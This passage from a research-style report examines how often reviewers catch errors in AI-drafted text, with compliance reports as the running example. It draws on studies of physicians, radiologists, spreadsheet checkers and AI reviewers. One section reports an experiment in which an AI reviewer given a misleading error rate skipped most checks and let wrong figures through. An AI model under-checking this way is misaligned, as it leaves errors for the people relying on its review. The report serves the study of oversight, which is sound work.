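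Spreadsheet studies show a similar gap between the share of errors that groups catch and the share they would catch if each reviewer missed errors independently. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (2016) reports a 1999 experiment by Panko in which individuals caught 63 percent of errors and teams of three caught 83 percent. With independent misses, the teams would have caught about 95 percent. In Bishop and McDaid's study, students corrected 58 percent of errors individually and 81 percent when the researchers pooled their results in threes, compared with about 93 percent if their misses had been independent.

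A second reviewer who knows what the first one did may add even less. According to *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, one observational study found that nurses carried out more than 90 percent of required medication double checks, but only about 1 percent of these were fully independent. In most cases the first nurse's information or behaviour influenced the second, and these checks did not significantly reduce errors.

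Engineers who estimate human error in nuclear plants have a formula for such dependence. In *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, Yang and Park (2026) give the chance that a second action fails after a first has failed as a + (1 − a)k. Here k is the chance that the second action fails if it is independent of the first, and a is the degree of dependence, from 0 for none to 1 for complete. The table applies the THERP handbook's standard levels of dependence to the invented bank, where k is 40 percent.

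| Degree of dependence (a) | Chance that the second reviewer misses what the first missed | Errors left from 1,000 drafts |
|---|---|---|
| None (0%) | 40% | 12.8 |
| Low (5%) | 43% | 13.8 |
| Moderate (14%) | 49% | 15.5 |
| High (50%) | 70% | 22.4 |
| The bank's worse case (67%) | 80% | 25.6 |
| Complete (100%) | 100% | 32.0 |

Yang and Park warn that the handbook gave no documented basis for its levels. Their estimates of dependence, from students operating a simulated reactor, range from 20 to 100 percent, but each is based on only one or two joint failures. The railway data imply a dependence of about 26 percent between two code readers, which would leave the bank with about 18 errors.

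The bank's worse case is more pessimistic than the railway figure implies, but that figure reflects only the fact that some faults are harder to find than others. If reviewers also shared a faulty source or relied on a colleague's approval, the result would move towards 25.6, although nobody appears to have measured how far reviewers' errors depend on each other in compliance documents.

Using a different method for the second check helps more than repeating the first. In the railway study, code readers missed one fault 78 percent of the time, though only 19 percent of testers missed it, and testers almost always missed another fault that most readers found. A reader and a tester together would miss 18.9 percent of faults, slightly fewer than if their misses were independent. A bank could get a similar mix by combining an ordinary check against the transactions with having the same work done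 twice independently.

Organisations that use a second AI to review output face the same problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models' errors are more alike when the models are more accurate or come from the same developer. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice tests, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, according to figures cited in *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026). These findings are a reason to choose an AI reviewer from a different developer, although agreeing on a wrong test answer is not quite the same as missing the same defect in a report.

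### How long is it worth checking?

So far the catch rate has been a fixed number, but a reviewer who spends longer on a draft will usually find more defects. To study how long a reviewer should check, Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, uses a detection curve from search theory, which Koopman set out in a 1946 report for the US Navy. If a draft contains a defect, the chance of finding it within V minutes is 1 − exp(−V/κ), where κ is the mean time needed to find it. If κ is 5 minutes, a reviewer finds 63 percent of defects in 5 minutes and 86 percent in 10.

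A defect that the reviewer finds takes R minutes to repair. One the reviewer misses takes up c minutes later, often of someone else's time. The reviewer decides in advance how long to check and wants to minimise the total time.

After V minutes, the chance that the draft has a defect the reviewer has not found is q × exp(−V/κ). If there is such a defect, the reviewer has a roughly 1/κ chance of finding it in the next minute, which would save c − R minutes. The extra minute is worthwhile if q × exp(−V/κ) is greater than κ/(c − R).

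Before checking starts, V is zero and the left side is q. Checking is therefore worthwhile only if the AI's error rate exceeds κ/(c − R). Lijo's example sets κ at 5 minutes, R at 10 and c at 600, for an error that takes ten hours to fix. The threshold is then 5/590, or about 0.85 percent.

Under Lijo's condition, the reviewer should stop when the rate of escaped errors, q × exp(−V/κ), has fallen to the threshold. A reviewer who knows the AI's true error rate therefore lets errors through at the same rate, 0.85 percent, whether the AI gets 2 percent or 20 percent of drafts wrong. The checking time, κ × ln(q/threshold), rises with the AI's error rate.

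| Share of drafts with a defect | Best checking time per draft | Catch rate | Escaped errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15.8 minutes | 96% | 0.85% |
| 8% | 11.2 minutes | 89% | 0.85% |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 58% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | none | 0% | 0.5% |

A better AI therefore saves time but doesn't improve quality until its error rate drops below the threshold. Above the threshold, each tenfold fall in the error rate saves about 11.5 minutes per draft in this example. The catch rate also falls, because a long search is no longer worth the time.

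With Lijo's values, reviewers catch 60 percent of errors in about 4.6 minutes of checking. The reviewers at the invented bank should spend another 6.6 minutes on each draft, which would cut the number of errors they miss from 32 to between 8 and 9.

Making errors easier to find can also improve quality. If linking each figure to its source halved κ to 2.5 minutes, the threshold would fall to 0.42 percent and half as many errors would escape. A higher c has a similar effect because it justifies longer checking. The harm from a false statement in a SAR is hard to express in minutes, but it could well be equivalent to more than ten hours of work.

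### Where the calculation stops holding

The result depends on the reviewer counting the full cost of an escaped error. Suppose the bank's reviewers bear only a tenth of it and so act as if c were 60 minutes. Their threshold for checking rises to 5/50, or 10 percent. Since the AI's error rate is only 8 percent, their best choice for themselves is to check nothing, and all 80 errors escape.

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) analyse this conflict in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, using a related mathematical model in which a worker chooses whether to give a task to an AI and how hard to check the result. The worker and the employer can value success, failure and effort differently. Huang and colleagues show that a tiny difference in checking ability can switch a worker from checking the output to accepting it unchecked, even if the worker has no bias or misunderstanding.

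Pay could align the two sets of interests, but this can be expensive. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes a model by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon in which the pay needed to keep reviewers vigilant rises sharply as the AI becomes more reliable, because reviewers spend their effort on output that is almost always right.

Lijo also treats κ as constant, although rare errors may be harder to notice. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched for visual targets. When target prevalence fell from 50 percent to 1 percent, the share of targets missed rose from 7 to 30 percent. This may be partly because people searched for less time, which Lijo's calculation already allows for. If reviewers also pay less attention when errors are rare, κ rises as the AI improves,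 and more errors could escape than before.

The exponential curve also assumes that a reviewer with enough time would find every defect. This is plausible for a wrong figure, but not for a breach of a rule that the reviewer does not know. Including such blind spots changes the main result of the calculation, because a better AI then does improve quality by making fewer of the errors that the reviewer cannot see. If a reviewer cannot find a share b of the defects, the lowest achievable rate of escaped errors is the threshold plus b × q. With b at 20 percent, this is 2.4 percent when the AI gets 8 percent of drafts wrong, and about 1.2 percent when it gets 2 percent wrong.

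Lijo tested two other detection curves, in which the chance of finding a defect either falls or rises as the search goes on. In both, the escape rate changed with the AI's error rate, and the logarithmic rule for checking time no longer held. The escape rate is also only approximately constant if the reviewer stops at the first defect. With the values above, it is 0.84 percent when 2 percent of drafts are defective and 0.60 percent when 30 percent are, so the better AI leaves slightly more errors. The equations allow only one important defect per draft and leave out false alarms and errors introduced during repair.

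### A reviewer who trusts the AI too much

A reviewer who believes that the AI's error rate is a tenth of its true value will check too little. In Lijo's example, this reviewer spends 11.5 fewer minutes looking for errors and, because fewer are found, slightly less time on repairs, which saves about 12 minutes per draft. But the rate of escaped errors rises from 0.85 to 8.5 percent, which adds about 46 minutes per draft later, for a net loss of about 33 minutes.

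These figures hold when the true error rate is above ten times the threshold, or about 8.5 percent. The invented bank's error rate is just below that. A reviewer there who believed the rate to be 0.8 percent would not check at all, and the loss would be about 31 minutes per draft. The loss from overestimating the error rate tenfold is smaller, at about 7 minutes.

The exact losses depend on the exponential curve, but Lijo proves that under any detection curve, a reviewer who underestimates the error rate spends no more time checking than a well-informed one and lets through at least as many errors.

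Lijo then tested this on AI reviewers. Claude Haiku 5.5 drafted briefs that gave the revenue, net income and operating margin of three companies, nine figures in all. The figures came from quarterly filings made after the models' training data were collected. In some drafts, Lijo replaced one figure with a wrong one, such as a figure from an earlier period. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed the briefs with a tool that showed one line of a company's accounts at a time. It was instructed to count each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as a loss of 10 hours. Checking all nine figures therefore saved time only if more than 4.5 percent of briefs contained an error.

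In the main comparison, 30 percent of the drafts contained a wrong figure. When Lijo told the reviewer the true rate, no wrong figure got through in 40 briefs. When Lijo told the reviewer that the rate was 3 percent, the reviewer made about seven fewer lookups per brief, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5 percent of the briefs. The skipped lookups saved about 21 minutes per brief at the stated time per lookup, but the missed errors added 135 minutes later.

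The misinformed reviewer opened fewer lines, but its judgment was no worse. It corrected the brief every time it opened a line that exposed the wrong figure. In another 40 reviews, Lijo gave it the same 3 percent error rate for the drafter and told it to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified. In 26 of those reviews, it called the rate unverified and then checked nothing. The warning was therefore a poor substitute for an accurate error rate.

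Other results fit the equations less well. Under the equations, the best checking time should rise gradually with the error rate, but in 96 percent of the reviews where the reviewer knew the true rate, it looked up either none or all nine of the figures. Looking up all nine exposed every planted error, so the experiment could not test whether the escape rate stays constant as the AI improves.

This is one small study by a single author, who used Claude to help run it and write it up. It is also weak evidence about compliance officers, because its reviewer was an AI that followed the costs given in its instructions. A compliance officer has no such list of costs and may be tired or under pressure to finish.

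The study also included drafts without planted errors, and the drafting model made no mistakes in 140 of these. The reviewer checked every line of 20 of them and corrected nothing. Drafting and review together cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long as having the stronger model write the brief alone. Lijo concludes that, at these stakes, the 140 clean drafts justified skipping the review.

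## How often do human reviewers catch the errors?

The closest test of a compliance reviewer's task comes from medicine. More than 100 health systems use generative AI to draft replies to patients' online messages. The clinician can send the draft, edit it or write a new reply.

### Twenty physicians and four planted errors

In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, Biro and colleagues (2025) asked 20 practising primary care physicians to review and edit AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages in a simulated inbox. Four drafts contained a serious error. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists them: a typo in a medicine's name, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and a reply that mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening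 complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug.

The 20 physicians in PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* missed two thirds of the erroneous drafts on average, a catch rate of about one third. Each of the four errors got past at least 13 of them. Only five flagged the ketoacidosis, although it was among the most dangerous errors. One physician corrected all four, and the other 19 each sent at least one reply with an error in it. At the invented bank, where 80 of 1,000 drafts are defective, a catch rate of one third would let about 53 defective drafts through.

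Between 35 and 45 percent of the physicians sent each erroneous draft unedited. At least 65 percent missed each error, so at least 20 percent edited the draft but left the error in. A compliance department that treats an edit as proof of careful review would count those replies as checked.

Afterwards, 19 of the 20 physicians called the drafts helpful, 18 trusted them and 15 thought they were safe to use. At least 14 of those 15 had sent a reply that contained an error.

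Other reviewers have caught a larger share of errors. In the studies described earlier, experts disagreed with 44 percent of an AI system's planted errors, and people working alone found or corrected about 60 percent of the errors in spreadsheets. But the researchers had asked the spreadsheet users to look for errors, while the physicians also had to answer patients. A compliance officer with a queue of reports probably works in conditions closer to the physicians'.

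With so few participants, the catch rate for any one error is imprecise. Five catches out of 20 are compatible with a true rate of about 9 to 49 percent. Four errors are also too few to show which kinds are hardest to find.

### What carries over to compliance staff

The planted errors are similar to errors that occur in compliance work. A wrong letter in a medicine's name is like a wrong digit in an account number, because a reviewer can catch either by comparing the draft with the record. Outdated vaccination advice is like a draft based on last year's reporting rule. The two missed emergencies are like a narrative that describes a customer's payments correctly but leaves out the pattern that makes them suspicious.

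Physicians and investigators also both approve text in their own field, and most of what they read is correct. The physicians arguably had the easier task, because most of the evidence they needed was in a short message, whereas an investigator may have to compare a narrative with hundreds of transactions.

Compliance staff have some advantages over the physicians, since they usually have weeks to file a suspicious activity report and a second person may read it. The physicians may also have been less careful in the simulation than at work because their mistakes couldn't harm real patients, although people who know researchers are watching can also take more care than usual.

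Evidence from real clinics suggests that the simulation may overstate how often clinicians send a draft unedited. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies of AI-drafted patient messages. In live settings, clinicians used between 12 and about 36 percent of the drafts, and an error in an unused draft does no harm. In one of these studies, they used only 2.6 percent of drafts with minimal edits or none.

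This protection depends on reviewers being free to start again. A bank that wants to save time may expect its analysts to work from the draft every time, and they would then be in the same position as the physicians in the simulation.

### Reviewers can disagree about what counts as an error

Biro and colleagues knew which drafts contained errors because they had chosen them, but in ordinary work two competent reviewers may disagree about whether a draft contains an error.

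Xue, Zhang and Zhu (2026), in *Generative AI for Analysts*, used a language model to sort the contents of financial analysts' reports. Two research assistants independently checked 198 segments of its work. On a conservative measure of their agreement, the error rate was 2.8 percent for the sources an analyst had used, 8.7 percent for the analytical methods and 10.8 percent for the topics. Some of the higher rates may reflect differences between the checkers rather than mistakes by the model, because the boundary between two topics is partly a matter of opinion, while the source named under a chart is close to a plain fact.

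Compliance documents raise both questions of fact and questions of judgement. Two reviewers should agree on whether a payment was $9,000 or $90,000, but they may disagree on whether a narrative explains the suspicion well enough, or whether a customer's behaviour fits the legal definition of structuring. The catch rate for errors of judgement therefore depends on whose judgement the organisation uses as the standard.

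### Following a wrong answer, and missing what the system leaves out

Medical writing, including *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging*, has standard names for the two forms of automation bias. An error of commission is following a system's wrong output, and an error of omission is overlooking a problem the system did not point out.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment that gives a clear measure of the first form. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. The radiologists believed a new AI product was suggesting a category for each image, but the researchers had prepared the suggestions themselves. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust in the product, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

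| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the images wrong when the suggestion was wrong. When the suggestion was correct, the three groups performed almost equally, so a manager who saw only those cases could not have told which radiologists would notice a bad suggestion.

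For a compliance team, the experiment is most relevant to short judgements such as "suspicious" or "not suspicious", where the system suggests an answer and the person accepts or changes it. A long narrative gives the reviewer more to compare with the file, but also more places to miss an error. In the experiment, 12 of the 40 suggestions were wrong, a much higher share than a bank would accept from a system in daily use.

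Two of the four errors in the physicians' inbox tested the second form of automation bias. The drafts did not mention a possible blood clot or ketoacidosis, and most physicians did not raise these dangers either. A draft that offers a plausible explanation can make it harder to think of another. Biro and colleagues list this among several possible causes, including confirmation bias and burnout, but their experiment could not separate them. In a bank, a narrative that attributes a customer's transfers to a romance scam could similarly keep a reviewer from asking whether the customer is moving money for someone else.

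### Fluent text

Many writers share NIST's concern that a confident tone leads people to believe false output, but the evidence for it is limited. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluent language makes automation bias more likely, but notes that none of the studies it identified had tested this directly. A direct test would give reviewers the same errors in fluent and clumsy prose and compare how many they catch in each.

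There is some indirect evidence that readers' impressions can differ from the quality of the content. Hu and colleagues describe a study in which 30 laypeople rated replies to patients' messages. They were more satisfied with the AI's replies than with the clinicians', but their satisfaction did not always match the clinicians' ratings of the information's quality. Professional reviewers know more than lay readers, so this mismatch may be smaller for them.

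Sarah Preum, a computer scientist at Dartmouth, and her colleagues analysed more than 146,000 primary care conversations and found that AI can "sound like a doctor but not think like one", according to an article reposted by C4TBH, a health-technology site. A compliance draft can likewise use all the expected phrases about "unusual activity" without giving a good reason for suspicion.

### Workload

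Generative AI can save writing time but leave people with more to check. FactSet, a financial data company, added an AI tool called Mercury to its platform in December 2023. Xue and colleagues used the launch to study what happens when analysts suddenly have access to much more information. They matched analysts' reports to the companies covered, which gave 46,853 observations from January 2022 to October 2024, and compared how reports that cited FactSet changed after the launch with how other reports changed.

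The FactSet reports used 26 percent more distinct sources and 21 percent more analytical methods than before, and their coverage of topics was 24 percent broader. More of them appeared within three days of a company's earnings announcement. But their earnings forecasts became less accurate relative to other analysts' forecasts for the same company.

The decline occurred mainly among analysts who covered complex portfolios, worked in small teams or revised forecasts for several companies on the same day. It was weak or absent among analysts with lighter demands.

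Xue and colleagues tested whether worse information explained the decline in some analysts' accuracy. They trained a statistical model to predict earnings from the contents of the reports, the companies' financial data and recent forecasts. The model's accuracy did not fall, even for the groups in which the analysts' accuracy did. The decline was also not concentrated in the quickest reports, which makes haste a less likely cause. Xue and colleagues conclude that the analysts lacked the attention to verify and weigh everything the system gave them. The FactSet reports also contained more conflicting signals about a company's prospects, which take more thought to resolve.

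Xue and colleagues could see which reports cited FactSet, but not who had used Mercury. They also measured the quality of forecasts, not the share of AI errors that analysts caught. Their result is still a reason to expect trouble in compliance work when a system gives a busy investigator a longer narrative with more evidence on both sides.

Hirshleifer and colleagues (2019), cited by Xue and colleagues, found that analysts' performance declines as they make more forecasts in a day. If reviewers tire in the same way, they check drafts less well later in the day.

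Reviewers may not notice the strain. In the physicians' test, 16 of the 20 said that the drafts reduced their mental workload. The drafts may well have saved them effort in writing, but their workload could also have fallen because they checked less.

Clinicians who check AI drafts carefully can lose the time they hoped to save. The Dartmouth analysis found that the drafts do not consistently reduce the work of answering patients and can add editing. In a trial that Hu and colleagues describe, physicians with access to AI drafts spent more time reading and no less time replying.

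### Errors become harder to catch as they become rarer

As models improve and errors become rarer, reviewers may miss a larger share of them. In a visual search experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 30 percent of rare targets and 7 percent of common ones.

If the same rates held for reviewers of AI drafts, they would find 465 errors and miss 35 in 1,000 drafts of which half were defective. In 1,000 drafts from a much better model, with only ten errors, they would find seven and miss three. Far fewer errors would escape with the better model, but a manager relying on the earlier catch rate would expect reviewers to miss fewer than one, and they would miss about four times as many as expected.

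A better model would let more errors through in total only if reviewers' miss rate rose by a larger factor than the model's error rate fell. If the model made half as many errors, reviewers would have to miss more than twice the share they missed before. That is possible for a careful team that misses 10 percent of errors, but not for people who already miss two thirds, as the physicians did, because twice that share is more than 100 percent.

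Reading also differs from visual search because a target in an image is visible, while a reviewer may have to open another file to discover that a sentence is false. Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians became less vigilant because most of the drafts were sound, but they could not test this because they did not vary the number of errors. *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging* describes an experiment in which physicians saw correct and incorrect diagnostic suggestions in different orders. The order did not affect whether they accepted later suggestions. This is some evidence that a run of good suggestions is not enough to make people less vigilant, but the experiment did not vary how common the errors were.

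If the effect applies to documents, most experiments overstate what reviewers would catch at work. Four of the physicians' 18 drafts (22 percent) were wrong, as were 30 percent of the suggestions in the main part of the mammogram experiment. If a system gets only 1 percent of its drafts wrong, its reviewers might not match even those results. The remaining errors may also be harder to see if improvements to the model remove the obvious ones first.

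### People and AI together, compared with either alone

Review may still be useful if reviewers catch only a third of the errors. Whether a person and an AI together outperform the better of the two working alone is a separate question.

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found that humans and AI together performed worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The difference was about a quarter of a standard deviation (pooled effect −0.23, 95 percent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

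Adding the AI improved the result when people alone were better than the AI, but adding a person made the result worse when the AI alone was better, presumably because people rejected some of its good answers and accepted some of its bad ones. Combining people and AI reduced performance in decision tasks, such as classifying an image. Combinations did significantly better in content-creation tasks, though only a small minority of the results came from those tasks.

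One study in Hu and colleagues' review fits the more favourable result for creation. It compared retina specialists' answers to 21 typical patient questions with answers from several AI systems and with GPT-4 answers that an expert had worked on. The GPT-4 answers with expert input scored best for quality, and the experts reported that these took less time than writing an answer themselves.

Reviewing a compliance draft can involve creating content, as when an investigator rewrites a narrative, or making a decision, as when an investigator only chooses between "approve" and "reject". The meta-analysis therefore gives more reason for optimism about reviewers who edit the text than about those who only approve or reject it.

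The experiments in the meta-analysis date from 2020 to 2023, so their results are best treated as historical. Models have improved a great deal since then and now outperform people at more tasks. If reviewers' decisions still lower accuracy where the model outperforms people, they will do so in more cases than in 2023. Later experiments would need to confirm this, and only tests on real compliance documents would settle it for banks.

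### What staff say they do

Surveys from 2026 suggest that many people do not review AI output thoroughly. Several of these surveys come from companies that sell products to address the problem.

Smarsh, which sells software for recording and monitoring business communications, surveyed UK finance and insurance workers. FF News' *Smarsh UK Study Shows AI Communications Surge Across Financial Services* (2026) reports that 34 percent used generative AI for compliance documentation and 69 percent said it increased the amount of content they produced. Only 41 percent said they thoroughly review AI output and make significant edits before sending or publishing it.

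The 41 percent figure combines thorough review with significant editing. Someone who checks every fact and finds nothing to correct may have given a different answer, so the share who review carefully could be higher. FF News also comments that people thoroughly review fewer than half of the outputs, but the survey counted people, not documents.

Workiva, which sells corporate reporting software, surveyed 2,272 finance, risk and sustainability professionals, including 847 top executives (Lagonsin, 2026, *Executives trust AI despite errors, Workiva survey finds*). Among the executives, 84 percent were at least somewhat confident in the accuracy of AI output in an annual report without human review. Accounting Today's *84% of execs trust AI is accurate* splits this into 45 percent who were very confident and 39 percent who were somewhat confident. Practitioners, who are closer to the drafts,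 were a little less trusting, at 76 percent (Corporate Compliance Insights, 2026, *26% of Execs Say Audit Has Caught Public-Facing AI Mistake*).

In the same survey, 26 percent of executives said that internal audits had detected AI errors that reached the board or people outside the company (Workiva, *One in Four Executives Say AI Errors Have Reached External Audiences*, 2026). Workiva's announcement is clear that the errors had got out before the audits found them, although Lagonsin writes that the audits found them first. The figure doesn't measure the error rate, because a company with one wrong sentence in a year counts the same as one with hundreds, and a company that never audits its AI output will report no errors.

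Compliance departments often require review without checking whether it happens. Ethisphere (2026) surveyed the ethics and compliance teams of 134 organisations, most of them large and multinational, and found that they broadly expect a person to review AI output before anyone uses it. But only 32 percent monitor or audit the use of AI tools, and only 15 percent require staff to document AI-assisted work. Most of the teams would therefore struggle to say how often their reviewers read a draft, let alone how many errors they catch.

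Some staff act on AI output with no expert review. Wright (2026), in *Teams that skip AI output verification accuracy suffer for it*, reports on a survey of sustainability, compliance, safety and legal professionals at multinational companies. Forty percent of compliance teams said they always or often act on AI-generated regulatory guidance without expert review. The survey appears to come from Enhesa, whose count of regulatory changes opens the article. Enhesa has a commercial interest in the finding because it sells compliance information that combines AI with human expertise, as slides by its manager Rolim (2025) show.

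### Do teams that check get fewer fines?

Hodge (2026) writes in *Compliance teams failing to check their own AI outputs, says report* that compliance teams that skip checks on AI output are nearly three times as likely to report a regulatory fine as teams that do not. This figure may come from the same survey.

The same ratio could arise even if checking did not prevent fines. Suppose that 100 compliance teams are short of staff and 100 are well resourced. Regulators fine 40 percent of the understaffed teams' companies and 5 percent of the others, for reasons unrelated to AI. Eighty of the understaffed teams skip their checks, compared with 20 of the well-resourced ones.

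| | Teams that skip checks | Teams that check |
|---|---|---|
| Understaffed teams | 80, of which 32 fined | 20, of which 8 fined |
| Well-resourced teams | 20, of which 1 fined | 80, of which 4 fined |
| All teams | 100, of which 33 fined | 100, of which 12 fined |

Teams that skip checks have 2.75 times as many fines, but checking makes no difference among teams with similar staffing. Staffing accounts for the whole gap because it affects both the checks and the fines. Company size could have a similar effect if large companies face more regulators and have more AI output than their staff can read.

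Regulators often take years to impose a fine, so some of the fines may punish conduct from before the team used generative AI. People who admit that they skip checks may also be more willing to admit to a fine. And "nearly three times" could mean 3 percent against 1 percent or 60 percent against 20 percent, a difference that would matter to a company deciding how much to spend on review.

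## What makes reviewers catch more?

Reviewers miss errors partly because a draft doesn't show where its errors are, and partly because checking takes effort that usually proves unnecessary. An organisation can direct reviewers' attention to likely errors, make checking easier, or make it harder to skip.

### Marking doubtful passages

Software can compare a draft with its sources and highlight sentences that lack support, so the reviewer spends more time on them. It can also list source content that the draft omits.

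MIT and the consulting firm Accenture tested this in a field experiment described in *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors* (MIT Sloan Management Review). Chakraborty's *Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors* (2024) reports that 140 Accenture research professionals had 70 hours to write two executive summaries of company profiles, and could use as much or as little of a supplied ChatGPT text as they liked.

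One group saw orange marks on statements that might be false and a blue list of prompt content that the output had left out. A second group also saw purple marks on text that matched the prompt or reference sources. The third group saw plain text.

The plain-text group missed 31 percent more errors than the others in the first task and 10 percent more in the second. It found 17 percent of the omissions, compared with 54 percent for the group with orange and blue marks and 48 percent for the group with all three colours. The three-colour group took 43 percent longer than the plain-text group on the first task and 61 percent longer on the second, while orange and blue marks alone caused no statistically significant delay.

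The article does not give the underlying error rates, so missing "31 percent more" errors could mean missing 50 percent rather than 38, or 10 percent rather than just under 8. The researchers also deliberately left some errors unmarked, but the article does not report a separate result for them. That result would have shown whether people read unmarked sentences less carefully, which is the main risk of marking errors.

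A real tool would probably do worse, because people helped place the marks in the experiment. The blue list also relied on the prompt, so it could not reveal anything the prompt left out.

Afterwards, all three groups gave almost the same answer when asked whether they were now more aware of the errors to look for. In Stackpole's *To help improve the accuracy of generative AI, add speed bumps*, Renée Gosline of MIT, who worked on the experiment, interprets this as overconfidence. It could also mean that the marks helped people with these two texts without teaching them anything general.

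*The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization* (Kamei, Sakata and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when the marks are wrong. Twelve people answered questions about AI-written texts based on fictional company documents, which they could open. They got 78 percent right without marks, 84 percent when a single colour marked doubtful sentences, and 87.5 percent when one colour marked contradictions of the source and another marked unsupported statements. Adding a written explanation of each mark brought no measured gain in accuracy, although participants tended to rank that version most useful.

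In a later round, the researchers reversed the marks in half of the texts. Participants got 90 percent right where the marks were correct. Where the marks were reversed, they got 79 percent right, about the same as with no marks. The two halves contained different questions, so the marks may not explain the whole difference.

A tool can miss fewer errors if it marks more of the text, but then the reviewer has more to read. *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) lets the user choose this balance for medical summaries. The user sets a limit, such as leaving no more than 15 percent of omissions unmarked on average, and the software uses documents with known omissions to find a threshold for marking sentences that meets it. At that limit, it marked 29 percent of the sentences in transcripts of medical consultations, but 62 percent or more in long hospital records. A bank's customer file is probably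 more like the hospital records, and rereading that much of it would save little time.

In 75 reviews by three clinicians, who were also co-authors of the study, the tool raised coverage of omissions from 50 to 79 percent without making the reviews longer. But the share that the clinicians detected themselves rose only to 60 percent. The 79 percent figure apparently includes omissions that the tool marked but the clinicians did not act on, so 60 percent is closer to the share that reviewers catch.

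### Making claims quick to check

A system can show the source passage beside each sentence so the reviewer does not have to search the file. This works only if checking the passage is much easier than doing the task from scratch.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) showed that explanations can reduce people's overreliance on AI in five experiments with 731 crowd workers (*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*). A simulated AI suggested which of four exits led out of a maze, and was wrong a fifth of the time. Some participants also saw its route drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall.

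In the largest mazes, the drawn route reduced the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted, because following a line was far easier than solving the maze. It made no such difference in small and medium mazes. A list of steps such as "left, up, right" contained the same information but did not help, presumably because it was tedious to follow. When the researchers coloured the route blue from the point where it crossed a wall, the 15 people who saw this version accepted none of the wrong suggestions.

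*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) found a similar pattern in 29 results from earlier research. In five of them, the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24, they did not. In the last three they did, but they also did better when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence score.

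Most of the unsuccessful explanations, including some tested on lending and fraud detection, showed which features had influenced the AI. The SHAP values described earlier do this.

In a compliance draft, a link from "four deposits of $9,000" to four rows in the bank's records works like the drawn route. But reviewers cannot use links to confirm that the draft mentions every important payment, and they cannot tell from any single passage whether a customer meant to evade a reporting rule.

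A link can also make a false statement more convincing. *HoT* (2025) tested AI answers in which coloured marks linked each step to facts in the question. People took 47 seconds to judge an answer with these marks, 15 seconds less than without them. They recognised 84 percent of the correct answers but only 55 percent of the wrong ones, and the marks tended to make them believe an answer. Kamei and colleagues saw a possible sign of the same problem. Their participants opened the source documents about 12 times per 20 texts with two-colour marks and 9 times when explanations were added, but the evidence for a real difference was weak.

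Displaying the full passage instead of a reference number should help reviewers notice when it does not support the sentence.

### Deciding before seeing the draft

A reviewer who forms a view before reading the AI's output has something to compare the draft with. Psychologists call this a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts quick acceptance and makes a person think.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three such steps on 199 crowd workers. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI with 75 percent accuracy gave suggestions. Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to decide before seeing the suggestion and could then change their answer, had to wait 30 seconds for it, or had to click a button to see it. The table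 shows how often they picked the right ingredient.

| Design | All questions | Questions where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Suggestion shown immediately | 56% | 8% |
| Forcing steps | 57% | 27% |

The forcing steps more than tripled accuracy when the AI was wrong, but people without AI still did much better on those questions. Across all questions, the steps made almost no difference to accuracy. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that the steps also made people reject more of the AI's correct suggestions. That tradeoff may be acceptable in compliance work if a false statement in a filing does more harm than a needless correction.

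The experiment is weaker evidence for deciding first in particular, because the three forcing steps did not differ significantly from one another. Waiting 30 seconds may have worked as well as making a decision first.

When the AI was wrong, people tended to perform best with the designs they liked and trusted least. On a five-point scale of how much they wanted to use the system, however, participants rated the forcing designs only slightly lower on average than the simpler ones (3.62 against 3.78), and the difference was not significant. They did find the forcing designs more complex. A bank that chooses review software by asking its analysts which version they prefer could therefore choose one that helps them catch fewer errors.

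The benefit also depended on the person. Among people who enjoy demanding thinking, the share who got both choices right when the AI was wrong rose from 2 to 11 percent. Among the others, it rose from 3 to 6 percent, which could be due to chance.

Forcing designs have been less successful in other studies. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three such designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites research in which such steps may have made automation bias worse. It also mentions alert fatigue, in which physicians who see too many warnings start to dismiss them. Similarly, an analyst who has to type notes before every draft might start typing anything that lets them continue.

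### Planting errors on purpose

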